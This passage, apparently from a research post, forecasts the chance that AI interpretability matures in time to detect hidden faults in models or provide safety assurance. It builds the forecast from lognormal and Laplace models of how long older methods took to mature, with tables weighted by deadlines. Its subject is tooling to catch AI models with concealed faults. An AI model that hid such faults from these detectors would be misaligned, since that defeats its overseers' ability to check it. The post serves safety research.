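Laplace's curve implies that half of all methods mature within a year of their first demonstration and ten out of eleven within ten years. Among the eleven older uses in the lag table, only X-ray crystallography of simple crystals matured in about a year, and at most three matured in less than ten. Laplace's rule ignores most of what is known here, though it is reasonable for someone with no other information.

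A long wait also affects the two forecasts differently. Under Laplace's rule, every failed year is evidence that the problem is hard. Under the lognormal curve, the first few failed years are very weak evidence because hardly any method matures that early, and a method in its teens is getting close to the usual age of maturity. Choosing an earlier start date therefore lowers the estimate from Laplace's rule and raises the one from the lognormal curve.

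The table shows the chance that interpretability matures by the end of 2030, given four possible starting years for the field. The first three come from the history in Barez and colleagues. The last, 2023, applies if sparse autoencoders began a new field.

| Clock starts at the end of | Lognormal, no speed-up | Lognormal, twice as fast from 2027 | Lognormal, five times as fast from 2027 | Laplace's rule, no speed-up |
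|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 16% | 30% | 58% | 9% |
| 2014 | 13% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| 2020 | 8% | 19% | 51% | 36% |
| 2023 | 3% | 12% | 45% | 50% |

The start date matters a fair amount if research continues at its old pace. It matters much less with a fivefold speed-up, which adds the equivalent of twenty years of research, more than most differences between the possible start dates.

### Using the actual lags

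The median of 25 years is close to the 26 years for the older methods that became routine and had a measured error rate. But the spread of 0.7 is too narrow. It implies that only 2% of methods mature within six years, whereas two of the eleven older uses did.

We can also estimate the chance by counting cases instead of using the curve. If CT scans took eight years to mature, about the longest the evidence allows, nine of the eleven uses were still immature after six years. Of those nine, only CT had matured by ten years, or 11%. By 26 years, the research age that a fivefold speed-up would produce, structural MRI and fMRI before brain surgery had also matured, bringing the total to three of nine, or 33%. Adding the Duke cancer signatures and the candidate-gene tests for depression as failures lowers the two figures to 9% and 27%.

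With so few cases, counting can miss large differences in the assumed speed-up. No older use took between 16 and 36 years to mature, so a threefold speed-up gives the same answer as a sevenfold one. Some of the cases also overlap, since crack inspection and crystallography each appear twice.

A smooth curve avoids those jumps. The ten finished lags have a spread of about 1.3, nearly twice the earlier figure. A lognormal with that spread and a median of 26 years gives a 12% chance that interpretability is ready by the end of 2030, or 43% with a fivefold speed-up. A wider spread makes both very short and very long lags more likely, so it raises the chance of being ready by an early deadline and lowers the chance for a late one.

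This curve still assumes that every method matures eventually. To correct for that, suppose a share f never does:

S(t) = f + (1 − f) × L(t)

where L(t) is the lognormal curve. Three of the thirteen older cases, counting the two failures from genetics, have not become dependable. An f of a quarter is therefore a reasonable guess, but it is probably too low because people forget most failed methods.

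### Adding the deadlines

The chance of being ready in time also depends on when the decision comes, and the deadline differs for each level of reliance.

We don't need to estimate the chance that interpretability will be ready to provide supporting evidence, because Anthropic already uses it this way, though how much it adds to behavioural tests is uncertain. Probes for known kinds of misuse are also fairly close to having dependable miss rates. They resemble the five fast methods, all of which matured within 16 years. Counting from 2014, interpretability will be 16 years old in 2030.

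A detector of hidden faults is the most important case. Developers will need one when AI does much of the research behind the next models, which could be soon. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) calls it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams, including those that work on AI. The weights in the table below therefore put about two-thirds of the probability on a deadline of 2030 or earlier.

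For assurance, the deadline is closer to the arrival of AI that outperforms experts at most kinds of work. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, which implies an overall chance of only about 20% by 2039.

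There are good reasons to plan for an earlier date than the panel's. The panel's median forecast was that at the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos before the survey had closed. Overseers may also need assurance about models that are dangerous in only one field. The weights for assurance therefore fall on earlier dates than the panel's, but on later dates than the weights for a detector.

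The remaining assumptions are that the lag is counted from the end of 2020 and that, for a detector, the median lag is 26 years, the spread is 1.3 and a quarter of methods never mature. For assurance, the median is 50 years, as it was for the five slow methods, the spread is again 1.3 and 80% of methods never mature. The 80% is a guess, because none of the older lags measures assurance, though the cold test of the F-111's wings came closest.

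As an example, take a detector with a deadline at the end of 2030 and no speed-up:

S(6) = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.870 = 0.903

S(10) = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.769 = 0.827

1 − 0.827 / 0.903 ≈ 8%

The table repeats this for the other deadlines. The bottom row shows the sum of the chances, each multiplied by the weight on its deadline.

| Deadline, end of | Weight for a detector | Detector ready, no speed-up | Detector ready, five times as fast | Weight for assurance | Assurance ready, no speed-up | Assurance ready, five times as fast |
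|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 35% | 4% | 19% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 2030 | 30% | 8% | 31% | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| 2035 | 25% | 17% | 47% | 30% | 3% | 9% |
| 2045 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40% | 5% | 13% |
| Weighted chance | | 11% | 34% | | 3% | 9% |

### What matters most

For a detector, the most important assumption is how many years' worth of research will fit in before the deadline. Two years at five times the old pace are worth ten years of research and give a 19% chance, while nine years at the old pace give 17%. Moving the start date back to 2014 lowers the weighted chances only slightly, from 11% and 34% to 10% and 30%. Assuming that half of methods never mature, instead of a quarter, lowers them more, to 7% and 22%.

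This also shows a flaw in the bottom row, which uses the same deadlines whether or not research speeds up. If AI makes research five times faster, it will probably bring dangerous capabilities forward too. The most relevant deadlines are then 2028 and 2030, for which the chances are 19% and 31%. If AI barely speeds up research, the deadline is more likely to be 2035 or 2045, for which the chances without a speed-up are 17% and 30%. The chances are therefore similar whether AI speeds up research a lot or barely at all. AI assistance improves them only if it speeds up interpretability more than the development of dangerous models.

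It may well do the opposite, because AI agents can run experiments quickly but can't easily supply natural faults with known answers. This is a good reason to prefer the low end of the range, about one in five.

For assurance, the share of methods that never reach it matters most. Lowering that share from 80% to 50% raises the weighted chance from 3% to 8% without a speed-up, and from 9% to 24% with one. Moving every deadline to the panel's median date of 2050 helps less. With the share still at 80%, it raises the two chances to only 6% and 14%.

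Amodei's bet is hard to reconcile with these numbers. A strong bet suggests a probability of perhaps 80% by 2035, while the table puts the chance of a detector by the end of that year at 17% to 47%. Even an unlimited speed-up could not raise the chance above 72%, because a quarter of methods never mature in this model. To agree with Amodei, someone would have to think that interpretability will mature faster than the older methods did and is also much less likely to fail. Complete access to the network is a reason to think so, but it has not yet let anyone measure how often a tool misses natural faults. A forecaster who expects that to change soon should explain how it will happen.
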